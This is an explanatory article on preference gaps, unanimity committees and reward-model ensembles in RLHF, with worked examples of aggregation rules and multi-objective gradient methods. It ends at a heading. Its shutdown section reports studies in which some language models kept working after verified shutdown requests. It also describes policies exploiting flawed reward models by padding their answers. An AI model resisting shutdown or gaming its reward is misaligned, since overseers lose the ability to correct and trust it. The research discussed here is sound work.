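# Reward-model ensembles and Pareto-constrained optimization as learned unanimity committees

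## What are preference gaps and unanimity committees?

A preference gap is a lack of preference between two options that survives a small improvement to either of them. The idea comes from philosophy and decision theory. A unanimity committee is a group that accepts a change only if no member loses by it and at least one gains. This idea comes from welfare economics, where such a change is called a Pareto improvement. The two ideas are connected because a group whose members all hold vetoes will often have no ranking of two options, even though every member has one.

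Machine-learning researchers have developed something similar. They sometimes train an AI system against several scores at once because they do not trust any single score or because they want the system to serve several goals. Some of their methods accept only changes that lower none of the scores.

### Preference, indifference and gaps

Logicians usually define these notions using one relation, "at least as good as". In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), an agent strictly prefers A to B if it ranks A at least as good as B but does not rank B at least as good as A. It is indifferent between them if it ranks each at least as good as the other, which makes them exactly equal. Its preferences are complete if, for every pair of options, it either strictly prefers one or is indifferent. If its preferences are incomplete, there is at least one pair in which it ranks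 neither option at least as good as the other.

A tie and a preference gap can look the same because in both cases the agent might pick either option. We can distinguish them by sweetening, which means making one option slightly better. Suppose a woman has identical offers from two law firms and does not mind which she takes. If one firm adds a thousand dollars to the salary and she then takes that offer, she was indifferent between the original two. Now suppose she is choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist, an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz that appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*. Neither career seems better to her. If the lawyer's salary rises by a thousand dollars, she is still torn, although she prefers the better-paid legal career to the worse-paid one. If the two original careers had been equal to her, anything better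 than one would have been better than the other. They were therefore not equal, and she has a preference gap.

*Take the sugar* (Hare 2010) gives the general pattern with four items. A person has no preference between A and B, prefers an improved A+ to A and an improved B+ to B, and still has no preference between A+ and B or between A and B+. The improvements have to be mild, because a large enough salary might well make someone prefer law. The salary needed is a rough measure of the gap's width.

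Some philosophers dispute the conclusion. One career may be better even though she cannot tell which, or, as John Broome holds, the word "better" may be too vague to settle the case. These alternatives are hard to rule out because we cannot directly observe how a person ranks the options. The same difficulty arises with an AI system, where the practical approach is to define preference by choice, as the economist Paul Samuelson proposed for people in 1938. Under this definition, a system prefers A to B if it reliably picks A when it can have either, and lacks a preference if it sometimes picks A and sometimes B.

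### A committee in which every member has a veto

John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend), connected gaps with vetoes in an essay called *Why Subagents?*. Its example is an agent that likes both pepperoni and mushrooms on a pizza but has no stable preference between the two toppings. Wentworth models the agent as a committee of two subagents, which are simpler agents inside the larger one. One cares only about pepperoni and the other only about mushrooms. Written as scores, the committee looks like this:

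| Pizza | Pepperoni member | Mushroom member |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both toppings | 1 | 1 |

A committee holding a plain pizza will swap it for any of the others, since nobody loses. Once it holds pepperoni, it refuses to swap for mushroom, because the first member's score would fall from 1 to 0. If it holds mushroom, it refuses the reverse trade, because the second member's score would fall. Adding a little money does not change this. If each member values a dollar at 0.1, a mushroom pizza plus one dollar scores 0.1 and 1.1, and the first member still vetoes the swap from pepperoni. The veto ends only at ten dollars. The committee therefore has a preference gap between pepperoni and mushroom. In this case there is no hidden ranking to discover, because the table contains everything there is to know about the members.

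Refusing trades in both directions doesn't cost an agent money the way cyclic preferences can, though it may look irrational. In the standard example of cyclic preferences, a collector prefers stamp A to stamp B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents for each trade up. A dealer can trade the collector through all three stamps and back to A, collect thirty cents, and then start again. Every trade a unanimity committee accepts raises at least one member's score and lowers none, so the sum of the scores always rises and the committee cannot return to an option it has traded away.

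Wentworth's more general claim is that any consistent ordering, meaning one without such circles, can take the form of a committee if there are enough members. For a finite list of options the construction is simple:

1. Write down every complete ranking of the options that agrees with the agent's preferences wherever it has them.
2. Give each ranking to one member.
3. If the agent prefers A to B, every member puts A higher, and the swap from B to A goes through.
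4. If the agent has no preference between them, some of the rankings put A higher and others put B higher, so each direction of the swap meets a veto.

Far fewer members are usually enough. Mathematicians call the smallest sufficient number the order dimension of the ordering. For the four pizzas it is two, because a single member would have to either rank pepperoni against mushroom or score them exactly equal, and sweetening either one would break a tie. With infinitely many options, the order dimension can be infinite. The result concerns only behaviour, so it does not imply that an agent with gaps contains anything like subagents.

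Economists had studied the same structure for choices under risk. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a version of utility theory that does not assume complete preferences. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved that preferences over lotteries can be represented by a set of utility functions if they satisfy the other standard axioms and the possible outcomes form a compact metric space, as any finite list of outcomes does. One lottery is then at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set.

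There is one thing the unanimity rule leaves open. A committee with a plain pizza would accept pepperoni and would also accept mushroom, and nothing in the rule chooses between them. If the pepperoni offer comes first, the committee takes it and then keeps it. Had the offers come in the other order, it would have ended with mushroom. Wentworth treated this as a merit of the model, and read a missing preference as a preference for staying put. A financial market behaves somewhat like this, since its prices and trades depend on how wealth has come to lie among the traders, and the traders will not vote to redistribute it. But "no preference between the two" and "a preference for whichever one it has" are different descriptions of an agent, and the pizza example does not separate them. (Wentworth has since withdrawn the claim that such a committee wastes nothing: *Why Not Subagents?*, written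 four years later, holds that the members would do better by trading with one another.)

### Reward models, ensembles and overoptimization

A reward model is the learned counterpart of a committee member. Developers commonly turn a language model from a text predictor into an assistant by training it further on human judgements. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers then fit a reward model, a network that scores each answer, so that the differences between scores predict these choices. Under the usual formula, an answer that scores one point above its rival should be preferred about 73% of the time, and one that scores two points above it about 88%. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This last stage changes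 the language model's policy, which is the rule by which it chooses its outputs.

A reward model only approximates what people like, and a policy under heavy training drifts towards the places where the approximation is wrong. Suppose the people who compared answers favoured thorough ones, which tended to be long. The reward model may have learned to reward length. At first the policy's answers become more thorough, and both their score and their true quality rise. Overoptimization begins later, when the policy starts padding its answers and the score keeps rising while the quality falls.

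Developers usually restrain this with a KL penalty, which takes its name from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. They keep a frozen copy of the policy, the reference policy, and train the new policy to maximize

average reward − β × KL,

where KL is the average, over the new policy's own outputs, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the reference probability. An output that the new policy produces twice as often as the reference policy contributes log 2, or about 0.69, each time it appears. The number β sets the price. With a high β the policy hardly moves, and with a low one it has room to overoptimize. The penalty takes no account of whether a change is for the better, so a policy that stays close to its reference under a heavy penalty has not thereby shown a preference gap. It may simply have found moving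 too expensive.

An ensemble addresses the problem in the reward model instead. Developers train several reward models, perhaps from different random starting points or on different shares of the comparisons, and use them together. The models tend to agree where human comparisons were plentiful. Their scores are more likely to differ on odd outputs, which an overoptimized policy produces. If a change has to satisfy every model, a flaw in one can't let a bad change through unless the others share that flaw.

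### Rival estimates and different objectives

A table of scores does not reveal why members of a committee disagree. If one member gives answer X a 3 and answer Y a 1, and a second member gives X a 1 and Y a 3, the unanimity rule ranks neither answer above the other. Improving X slightly, so that it scores 3.2 and 1.2, doesn't change this, because the second member still prefers Y. The committee therefore has a preference gap by the sweetening test.

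The two members may be rival estimates of a single reward, two networks fitted to the same sort of human comparison. One answer is then very likely better than the other, but there is too little evidence to tell which. More comparisons should bring the estimates together and close the gap. Alternatively, one member may score helpfulness and the other harmlessness. Both may then be perfectly accurate, and no amount of data would remove the conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar distinction between incomplete preferences that more knowledge or reflection would complete in exactly one way and those that nothing would complete, because people cannot measure the advantages of each side on a common scale.

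A veto from a rival estimate guards against error, and a sensible agent might respond by gathering more evidence. A veto from a separate objective instead protects something the other members do not measure. Anyone who wants a preference gap to last has reason to be wary of building it from rival estimates, because better data would gradually close it. In practice the two kinds of member mix, since a helpfulness score is itself an estimate and a committee could contain several estimates of each objective.

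### Shutdown and the question of attachment

Preference gaps interest AI safety researchers largely because of the shutdown problem, the problem of designing an agent that shuts down when told to, does not try to prevent or provoke the order, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) restates a theorem that the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects from staying on to what it expects from shutdown will reliably act to keep the shutdown button unpressed. Complete preferences make that preference hard to avoid. A useful agent has to prefer a long run that earns two dollars to an equally long run that earns one. If it is indifferent between the one-dollar run and an early shutdown, it must then prefer the two-dollar run to the shutdown. Thornley proposes training agents that rank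 runs of the same length but have a preference gap between any two runs of different lengths, however much either run is improved. A committee of two could represent that ordering if both members ranked equally long runs the same way, but one put every longer run above every shorter run and the other did the reverse.

Researchers disagree about how much this is needed. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) takes the position in its title. Thorstad replies that the arguments for expecting dangerous resistance to shutdown rest on further assumptions that no one has yet defended, and that an agent with no preference about how long it runs gives up whatever it would have gained by running longer. Current systems mostly comply with shutdown requests, but none always does. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted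 shutdown requests into recorded work sessions and gave seven current models a way to check that the requests were genuine. The models failed to comply in 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of tests in the three settings, and the highest rate for any one model was 11.7%. Some kept working after the check had confirmed the request.

Training that accepts only unanimous improvements might produce an agent with preference gaps, because the resulting policy may decline to switch between two options in either direction, as the pizza committee does. But there are two possible explanations for this refusal. The policy may have no ranking of the options, in which case it should not object to ending up with either. Or it may have status-quo attachment, which means it refuses changes because they are changes, however it ranks the options. The difference is very important for shutdown, because an agent that is attached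 to what it is doing will resist being shut down in the middle of a task. The question is whether training under a unanimity rule produces the first kind of agent or only the second.

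## How do the unanimity, minimum and mean rules differ?

An ensemble gives each answer several scores, so a training algorithm needs a rule for turning them into a decision. The unanimity rule compares a new answer with a baseline separately on each member's scores. The minimum and mean rules first merge each answer's scores into a single number, then compare those numbers. Merging rules out preference gaps, which the unanimity rule can leave when members disagree.

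### Three rules on one example

Suppose three reward models score answers to the same prompt. Let rᵢ(y) stand for the score that member i gives to answer y, and let the baseline s be the answer the policy gives now. Each rule replaces s with a new answer y under a different condition:

- Unanimity rule: rᵢ(y) ≥ rᵢ(s) for every member i, and rᵢ(y) > rᵢ(s) for at least one.
- Minimum rule: the lowest of the scores rᵢ(y) is higher than the lowest of the scores rᵢ(s).
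- Mean rule: the average of the scores rᵢ(y) is higher than the average of the scores rᵢ(s).

| Answer | Members' scores | Minimum | Mean | Unanimity rule, starting from s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | 4, 6, 8 | 4 | 6 | (baseline) |
| P | 5, 7, 8 | 5 | 6.67 | accepts |
| Q | 3, 12, 12 | 3 | 9 | first member vetoes |
| R | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | second and third members veto |

All three rules accept P, because two members score it above s and the third scores them equally. Only the mean rule accepts Q. The first member scores Q one point below s, but the others score it six and four points above, so the average is 9 for Q and 6 for s. Only the minimum rule accepts R, because the lowest score is 5 for R and 4 for s. It does so even though two of the three members score R below s.

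Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that the mean rule offers little protection against a faulty member. If one reward model overrates an answer, the policy can exploit the error even when the other models are accurate. The minimum rule protects the policy as long as at least one member does not overrate the answer. However, it protects only the level of the score, not the change from the baseline. If the third member is accurate, s is worth 8 and R only 5, so the minimum rule loses three points by choosing R.

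A third way of merging scores, which Coste and colleagues call uncertainty-weighted optimization, starts from the mean and subtracts a charge for disagreement:

score(y) = mean of rᵢ(y) − λ × variance of rᵢ(y)

The variance is the average squared distance of the members' scores from their mean, and λ sets how heavily it is penalized. With λ = 0.5, s scores 4.67, P 5.89, Q 0 and R 5, so the variance penalty accepts P and R, as the minimum rule does. With λ = 0.3, it accepts only P. Unlike the mean and minimum rules, the variance penalty can reject a change that no member scores lower. For example, an answer with scores of 4, 6 and 14 is better than s for one member and no worse for the other two, but its scores are so spread out that with λ = 0.5 it gets −1.33, well below 4.67 for s.

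*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) also considers the mean minus the standard deviation, and the median. The median works much like a majority vote. It gives Q a 12, because two of the three members score Q at 12, and it gives s a 6.

### Why a single score leaves no gaps

Under the unanimity rule, the first member vetoes a swap from s to Q. If the policy's current answer were Q, the rule would also block the reverse swap, because the second and third members would lose six and four points. Sweetening s by half a point for every member raises its scores to 4.5, 6.5 and 8.5, but some member still vetoes each swap. The gap closes only when every member adds a full point to Q, or six points to s. The unanimity rule ranks only two of the six pairs among the four answers, putting P above s and P above R, and leaves the other four pairs as gaps.

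The minimum and mean rules both rank s against Q. The minimum rule puts s ahead by 4 to 3, and the mean rule puts Q ahead by 9 to 6. Each rule gives every answer a single number, so any two answers are either ranked or exactly tied. The preferences are therefore complete, however many members contributed to the number. If two answers tie, any increase in one answer's number puts it ahead.

Ties under the minimum rule can look like gaps. P and R both have a minimum of 5. If the second member's score for P rises from 7 to 8, the minimum stays at 5 and the tie survives. But the minimum rule does not treat this change as an improvement, since the old P and the new P are also tied. A gap would require an improvement that the agent itself prefers, and if all three members raise their scores for P, the tie breaks at once. (The tie also means that the minimum rule can be indifferent where a committee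 is not. No member scores P below R, and two score it higher.)

An ensemble does not by itself give an agent preference gaps. A policy that perfectly maximized the minimum or the mean would follow a complete ordering, and a KL penalty would not change this, because it only subtracts another number from the score. If a policy trained on either objective shows a gap, the gap must come from something else, such as incomplete training.

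### The smallest gain over the baseline

There is a numerical rule that comes much closer to a veto. Instead of taking the lowest score, it takes the lowest gain over the baseline:

gain(y) = the smallest of the differences rᵢ(y) − rᵢ(s)

The smallest of several differences is nonnegative exactly when all of them are, so gain(y) ≥ 0 means that no member scores y below the baseline s. In the example, P has gains of 1, 1 and 0, so it scores 0. Q scores −1 and R scores −3. The baseline also scores 0 by definition, so an algorithm that maximizes this quantity needs a tie-breaker, such as the average gain, to ensure that it picks P over s.

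Researchers in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) have applied this idea to policies rather than single answers. In *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016) start with an inaccurate model of an environment and known limits on the model's errors. They look for the policy with the best worst-case gain over a baseline policy. This policy improves on the baseline where the model is accurate and falls back on the baseline elsewhere. Finding it exactly is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm does so efficiently in every case, so they use an approximation.

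In *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Cheng, Xie and colleagues apply the idea to learning from records of an older policy's behaviour. They train a second network to find a scenario that fits the records and in which the new policy does worse than the old one. The old policy's worst-case gain over itself is zero, so a policy that maximizes the worst-case gain cannot do worse than the old one, provided that the second network can represent the true values and the algorithm can choose the old policy. They call this relative pessimism, in contrast to absolute pessimism, which maximizes the worst-case score and guarantees an improvement only with well-chosen settings. The minimum rule is a form of absolute pessimism, and R is an example of how it can go wrong.

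Economists make the same distinction. In *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) consider who should receive job training when the records omit some of the reasons people took part. They define one criterion as a policy's worst-case welfare and another as its worst-case improvement.

The minimum rule scores each option by a single number, its smallest gain over the baseline, so it ranks every option. With s as the baseline, s and P tie at 0, followed by Q at −1 and R at −3, although the unanimity rule does not rank Q against R. The minimum rule's order also depends on the baseline. If Q is the baseline, Q scores 0, P −5, s −6 and R −7, so Q moves from third place to first.

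The choice of baseline matters for telling a preference gap from status-quo attachment. If the baseline is always the agent's current option, the agent refuses to move from s to Q and from Q to s, just as the unanimity committee does, but it does so because it ranks its current option first each time. If the baseline is fixed at s during training, the agent will prefer to return to s whenever it has Q, whereas a committee that ended up with Q would keep it.

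### Offsets and scales

Reward models trained on comparisons have no natural zero point, because training fits only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score a model gives on one prompt changes neither those differences nor the fit to the human judgements. Each model's scores on each prompt therefore have an offset that the data don't determine. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that a minimum or median across ensemble members with different offsets is "meaningless".

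The table below lists the answers each rule would accept in place of s. The second column uses the original scores. The third column adds 10 points to each of the first member's scores, and the last column instead multiplies each of them by 20. Neither change affects how the first member ranks the answers.

| Rule | Original scores | First member + 10 | First member × 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | P | P | P |
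| Minimum | P, R | P, Q | P, Q |
| Mean | P, Q | P, Q | P, R |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 | P, R | P, Q | Q |

With the offset, the first member's scores are no longer the lowest for any answer, so the minimum rule no longer reflects that member's objection to Q. The unanimity rule gives the same verdicts throughout, because each member compares y with s using its own scores and the offset cancels. The offset does not change the mean rule's ranking either, because it raises every average by the same amount. The change of scale does affect the mean rule, because it gives the first member far more influence than the others. Neither change affects the sign of an answer's smallest gain, but the change of scale can affect its size. Q's smallest gain falls from −1 to −20, which puts Q below R.

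The same holds when a committee compares whole policies by their average scores on the same prompts, because each prompt's offset adds the same amount to both averages. A more complicated distortion, such as squaring one member's scores, could change which policy has the higher average, and therefore whether that member vetoes.

Differences of scale are less of a problem in theory than offsets, because the usual training formula fixes the unit so that a one-point lead always means the same chance of being preferred. In practice, learned reward models often leave both the zero point and the unit uncertain, as Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *DARC*. Scores for different objectives may also come from different kinds of data.

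Developers can deal with offsets during training. Eisenstein and colleagues add a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each comparison, which pulls every member's scores towards the same centre. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a system for choosing which pairs of answers to compare, uses the same penalty to keep offsets from distorting the variance across its ensemble. In the original example, adding 10 to the first member's scores changes the variance from 18 to 0.2 for Q and from 0 to 22 for R, so the most disputed answer looks like the least disputed one.

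Another remedy is to subtract the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, do this and then add up the results as follows:

score(y) = sum over members of log σ(rᵢ(y) − rᵢ(reference))

Here σ converts a lead in points into a probability of being preferred. If the members' judgements are independent, the sum is the logarithm of the probability that y beats the reference on every criterion. Wang and colleagues describe this as a logical AND. For helpfulness, their reference was a score that about 15% of the starting model's answers would beat, and for harmlessness it was a stock refusal.

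With s as the reference in the three-member example, the probabilities are 12.5% for s, 27% for P, 26% for Q and 1% for R. Q therefore beats s despite the first member's objection. With three members, one can lose almost two points before the total must fall below the baseline's. The method limits how far one member's gains can offset another's losses, but it does not give any member a veto.

### One formula for the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty

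The mean rule, the minimum rule and the variance penalty began as separate proposals. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the kind of training that uses reward models):

score(y) = −β log [average over members of exp(−rᵢ(y)/β)]

The derivation treats the merging of scores as a contest with an imaginary opponent:

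1. The opponent wants y to score badly and chooses a weight qᵢ for each of the k members. The weights add up to one, and the score is the weighted average of the members' scores.
2. Unequal weights cost the opponent β times their KL divergence from equal weights. The opponent therefore minimizes the sum of qᵢrᵢ plus β times the sum of qᵢ log(kqᵢ).
3. Calculus gives the best choice, which makes each qᵢ proportional to exp(−rᵢ/β). Members with low scores receive more weight.
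4. When these weights go back into the expression from step 2, the separate rᵢ terms cancel and the formula above remains.

At β = 1.5, for example, the opponent puts 99.5% of the weight for Q on the first member.

The mean rule appears when β is very large, because unequal weights then cost too much. For small z, exp(−z) is close to 1 − z + z²/2. Using this in the formula gives

score(y) = mean − variance/(2β) + smaller terms

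and everything after the mean vanishes as β grows. Stopping after the second term gives the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). This is exact if the possible scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and is otherwise an approximation.

The minimum rule appears as β approaches zero. If m is the lowest score, the formula is equal to

m − β log [average over members of exp(−(rᵢ − m)/β)]

The average in brackets lies between 1/k and 1, because the lowest-scoring member contributes exactly 1 and no member contributes more. The second part therefore adds between zero and β log k to m, and this amount approaches zero as β does.

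The full formula never scores an answer below the lowest score any member gave it, but the variance penalty can. With λ = 0.5, which corresponds to β = 1, Q scores 0 under the variance penalty and 4.1 under the full formula. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance penalty as the default for small ensembles, because the formula's later terms are hard to estimate from a few scores. Even the variance is uncertain by about 71% with five members. They also set β equal to the coefficient of the KL penalty, which determines λ, but they note that β and the coefficient serve different purposes and need not be equal.

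Zou and colleagues use the same formula, with 1/β written as β, to choose among answers that a model has already produced. Their scores represent the satisfaction of different people. They point out that adding the same constant to every score adds that constant to the result. This does not solve the offset problem, because each member's scores may shift by a different amount.

No value of β turns the formula into the unanimity rule, because the formula gives every answer a single number and so ranks them all, while the unanimity rule leaves some pairs of answers unranked. The formula can come close for a particular baseline, such as s. At β = 1.5, s scores 5.22, P 6.14, Q 4.64 and R 5.00, so the formula accepts only P in place of s, as the unanimity rule does. This holds for any β between about 1.1 and 2.3. Below that range the formula also accepts R, and above it the formula also accepts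 Q. The two rules disagree if the baseline is Q, since the formula would then switch to s and the committee would not. They also disagree if Q becomes slightly less bad for the first member. An answer with scores of 3.8, 12 and 12 gets 5.44 at β = 1.5 and replaces s, although the first member still objects.

### The minimum rule as a cautious completion

The unanimity and minimum rules are more closely related in decision theory. *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) describes a person with two sets of preferences. The first contains only choices that the person could convince others are right, and may have gaps. The second is complete, because the person eventually has to choose, and contains choices that nobody could convince the person are wrong.

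The model concerns options whose results depend on unknown facts. It uses one utility function and a set of probability distributions over the facts, and we can think of each distribution as one expert's opinion. The first set of preferences follows the unanimity rule, under which option f is at least as good as option g if every expert gives f at least as much expected utility. The second set follows the minimum rule, under which f is at least as good as g if f's lowest expected utility across the experts is at least as high as g's. In *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020) explain the model in terms of scientists advising a government, each of whom can veto a claim that one policy is better than another.

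Gilboa and colleagues prove that two conditions connect the rules, given standard assumptions about each set of preferences:

- Consistency: if every expert ranks f at least as high as g, the complete preferences do too.
- Caution: if the experts do not all rank an uncertain option at least as high as a certain one, the complete preferences rank the certain option at least as high as the uncertain one.

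The example shows why these conditions lead to the minimum. R works like a certain option because all three members value it at 5. The first member values s at only 4, so the members do not all rank s at least as high as R, and Caution requires the complete preferences to rank R at least as high as s. Caution gives the same result for a certain option of any value above 4, because the first member ranks s below it. If the certain option is worth 4 or less, every member ranks s at least as high, and Consistency requires the complete preferences to do the same. The complete preferences must therefore value s at exactly 4, the lowest value any member gives it. The same argument works for any other option.

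Consistency is hard to reject, but Caution is much more demanding. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that many people find it unreasonable to judge an option by its worst case alone. Without Caution, the complete preferences could depend on only some of the experts. If they also have to satisfy the independence axiom of ordinary expected utility theory, they must use a single probability distribution from the set. The mean rule does this by giving every member equal weight, so it too completes the unanimous ordering. A completion can also be optimistic. *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020), which works with upper and lower bounds on each option's value, replaces Caution with an opposite condition and obtains "Reckless" preferences that use only the upper bound. In the example, an agent that looked only at the highest score would choose Q. The unanimity rule therefore doesn't imply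 the minimum rule's answer, and someone has to decide how to fill the gaps it leaves.

Filling the gaps in the unanimous ordering with the minimum rule can also make an agent reverse its own decisions. Bastianello and colleagues consider experts who agree that the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide has a one-third chance of being low, but don't know how the remaining two-thirds divides between medium and high. Suppose policy A pays 1 if sensitivity is low or high, and policy B pays 1 if it is medium or high. The lowest expected payoff is 1/3 for A and 2/3 for B, so the minimum rule chooses B. If the experts then learn that sensitivity is not high, the lowest expected payoff is still 1/3 for A but falls to 0 for B, because medium sensitivity may have had no chance, and the minimum rule switches to A. If they instead learn that sensitivity is high, both policies pay 1. The agent therefore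 chooses B while knowing that neither finding would make it prefer B to A. A unanimity committee doesn't rank A against B before or after the news, so it has no ranking to reverse. Bastianello and colleagues remove the inconsistency by adding experts to the group, but this creates more gaps in the unanimous ordering.

The theorem fits committees of rival estimates better than committees of separate objectives. Its experts disagree about facts but share one utility function, so one expert's 4 is meaningfully lower than another's 5. If one member scores helpfulness and another scores harmlessness, the comparison has no meaning until someone decides how many points of one are worth a point of the other. The unanimity rule doesn't need that decision because it never compares scores between members.

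## How can training raise every objective at once?

The unanimity rule can be used to test a proposed change to a policy, but not to find one worth testing. A language model's policy depends on billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and a random change to them will probably lower some member's score. Gradient methods instead calculate how each member's average score responds to each parameter, take a small step that should raise every score, and repeat from the new policy.

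### The condition for a common improvement

Let θ be the list of parameters and Jᵢ(θ) the average score that member i gives to the policy's outputs. The gradient gᵢ lists the rates at which Jᵢ rises as each parameter increases. A small step v, which is a list of changes to the parameters, changes Jᵢ by approximately

gᵢ · v

The dot product gᵢ · v multiplies each entry of gᵢ, the gradient of objective i, by the matching entry of the update direction v and adds up the results. If gᵢ · v > 0 for every i, a small enough step along v raises every objective, and v is called a common ascent direction. A policy with no common ascent direction is Pareto stationary.

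Suppose a policy has two parameters and is trained on two objectives with gradients g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−2, 1). Increasing the first parameter raises objective 1 but lowers objective 2 twice as fast. Training under the mean rule follows the average of the gradients, (−0.5, 0.5). Its dot products with g₁ and g₂ are −0.5 and 1.5, so this step lowers objective 1. The direction (0.1, 0.3) has a dot product of 0.1 with both gradients, so it raises both objectives at the same rate.

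### The minimum-norm rule

The multiple-gradient descent algorithm finds such a direction for any number of objectives. Jean-Antoine Désidéri, a French mathematician, developed it for engineering design and described it in a 2009 report, *Multiple-Gradient Descent Algorithm (MGDA)*. He proved in *Multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) for multiobjective optimization* (2012) that it converges to a Pareto stationary point if the objectives are smooth.

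The algorithm forms a weighted average of the gradients,

d = α₁g₁ + α₂g₂ + … + αₘgₘ,

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to one. It chooses the weights that make d as short as possible, which is why this is called the minimum-norm rule (the norm of a vector is its length, written |d|). A short argument shows why the shortest average works:

1. Move a small share t of the weight to objective i. The average becomes d + t(gᵢ − d).
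2. Its squared length is |d|² + 2t d·(gᵢ − d) + t²|gᵢ − d|².
3. This cannot be less than |d|², because d is the shortest average. For very small t the last term is negligible, so d·(gᵢ − d) cannot be negative.
4. Therefore d·gᵢ ≥ |d|².

Every objective rises at a rate of at least |d|². *Feedback Control for Multi-Objective Graph Self-Supervision* (2026) also derives this lower bound. Objectives with positive weight rise at exactly |d|², because the same argument applies to reducing their weight.

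If the shortest weighted average of the gradients is zero, there is no common ascent direction. Such a direction would have a positive dot product with every gradient, and therefore with every weighted average of them, but its dot product with the zero vector is zero.

For two objectives, Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, give the weight directly:

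α₁ = (g₂ − g₁)·g₂ / |g₂ − g₁|²

with any result below 0 or above 1 moved to the nearer limit. In the example this is 7/10, so d = 0.7 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (−2, 1) = (0.1, 0.3).

If g₂ is instead (−2, 0), the gradients point in opposite directions. The formula gives α₁ = 2/3, and the weighted average is zero. Any step that raises one objective lowers the other, and the algorithm stops.

Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska (2026) point out in *MGDA-Decoupled* that, among steps of equal length, the minimum-norm direction also maximizes the smallest gain across objectives, with the current policy as the baseline.

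Adding a constant to one reward model's scores doesn't change the direction, just as it doesn't change the smallest gain, but rescaling the scores does. If the second member's scores are multiplied by 10, the direction becomes (0.18, 0.39). Both objectives still rise, but objective 2 now gains only a tenth as much as objective 1 in the original units.

Sener and Koltun adapted the algorithm to neural networks trained on 2 to 40 tasks. The main computational burden is that each objective needs its own backward pass, which computes a gradient. For networks in which all the tasks share an internal representation, they reduced this to a single pass by using gradients with respect to that representation instead of the parameters.

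### GAPO: adjusting for the length of each gradient

Two methods from 2025 apply these ideas to language models. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a drawback of improving all objectives at equal rates. An objective near its best tends to have a short gradient, so the shortest average of the gradients gives it most of the weight and holds back the objectives with more left to gain.

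GAPO divides each gradient by its length raised to a power p before finding the shortest average. Objectives with positive weight in that average then rise at rates proportional to |gᵢ|ᵖ. With p = 1, the direction in the example is about (0.05, 0.22), which raises objective 1 at a rate of 0.05 and objective 2 at 0.12. The guarantee still holds because dividing a gradient by a positive number does not change the sign of any dot product.

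With two objectives and p = 1, the weights are always equal, because the shortest weighted average of two vectors of the same length is their midpoint. The paper's main text applies these weights to the rescaled gradients, but an appendix applies them to the original losses. If the experiments followed the appendix, GAPO with p = 1 used the plain average, which lowers objective 1 in the example.

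The guarantee can fail in two other ways. Li and colleagues save memory by calculating the weights from the network's last layer only, so a step could lower an objective by changing the other layers. They also offer P-GAPO, in which users set the weights on the rescaled gradients, so no member has a veto. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the step in the example is (−0.52, 0.36), which lowers objective 1.

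Li and colleagues tested GAPO on Mistral-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, using one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. They compared it with training on either reward alone, with the unmodified minimum-norm rule, and with two existing methods. Safe RLHF maximizes helpfulness subject to a limit on harm, and Fast RL adjusts the weights of the rewards during training. These are the average scores on test prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset they used for training:

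| Training method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 2.33 | 1.78 |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 |
| Fast RL | 6.93 | 6.08 |
| Minimum-norm rule | 7.34 | 5.94 |
| GAPO, p = 1 | 7.48 | 7.92 |
| GAPO, p = 2 | 7.67 | 6.81 |

Training on one reward sharply lowered the other score, while the minimum-norm rule and GAPO raised both scores well above the starting model's. Both versions of GAPO also beat the minimum-norm rule on both scores, so the minimum-norm policy was not Pareto optimal, and a unanimity committee would have agreed to replace it with either GAPO policy. The same reward models were used to train and score the policies, so these scores could not reveal overoptimization. Li and colleagues also used GPT-4o as a judge, on 129 prompts for helpfulness and 83 for harmlessness, and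 it rated GAPO with p = 1 higher than Safe RLHF.

### PAMA: a veto on each answer

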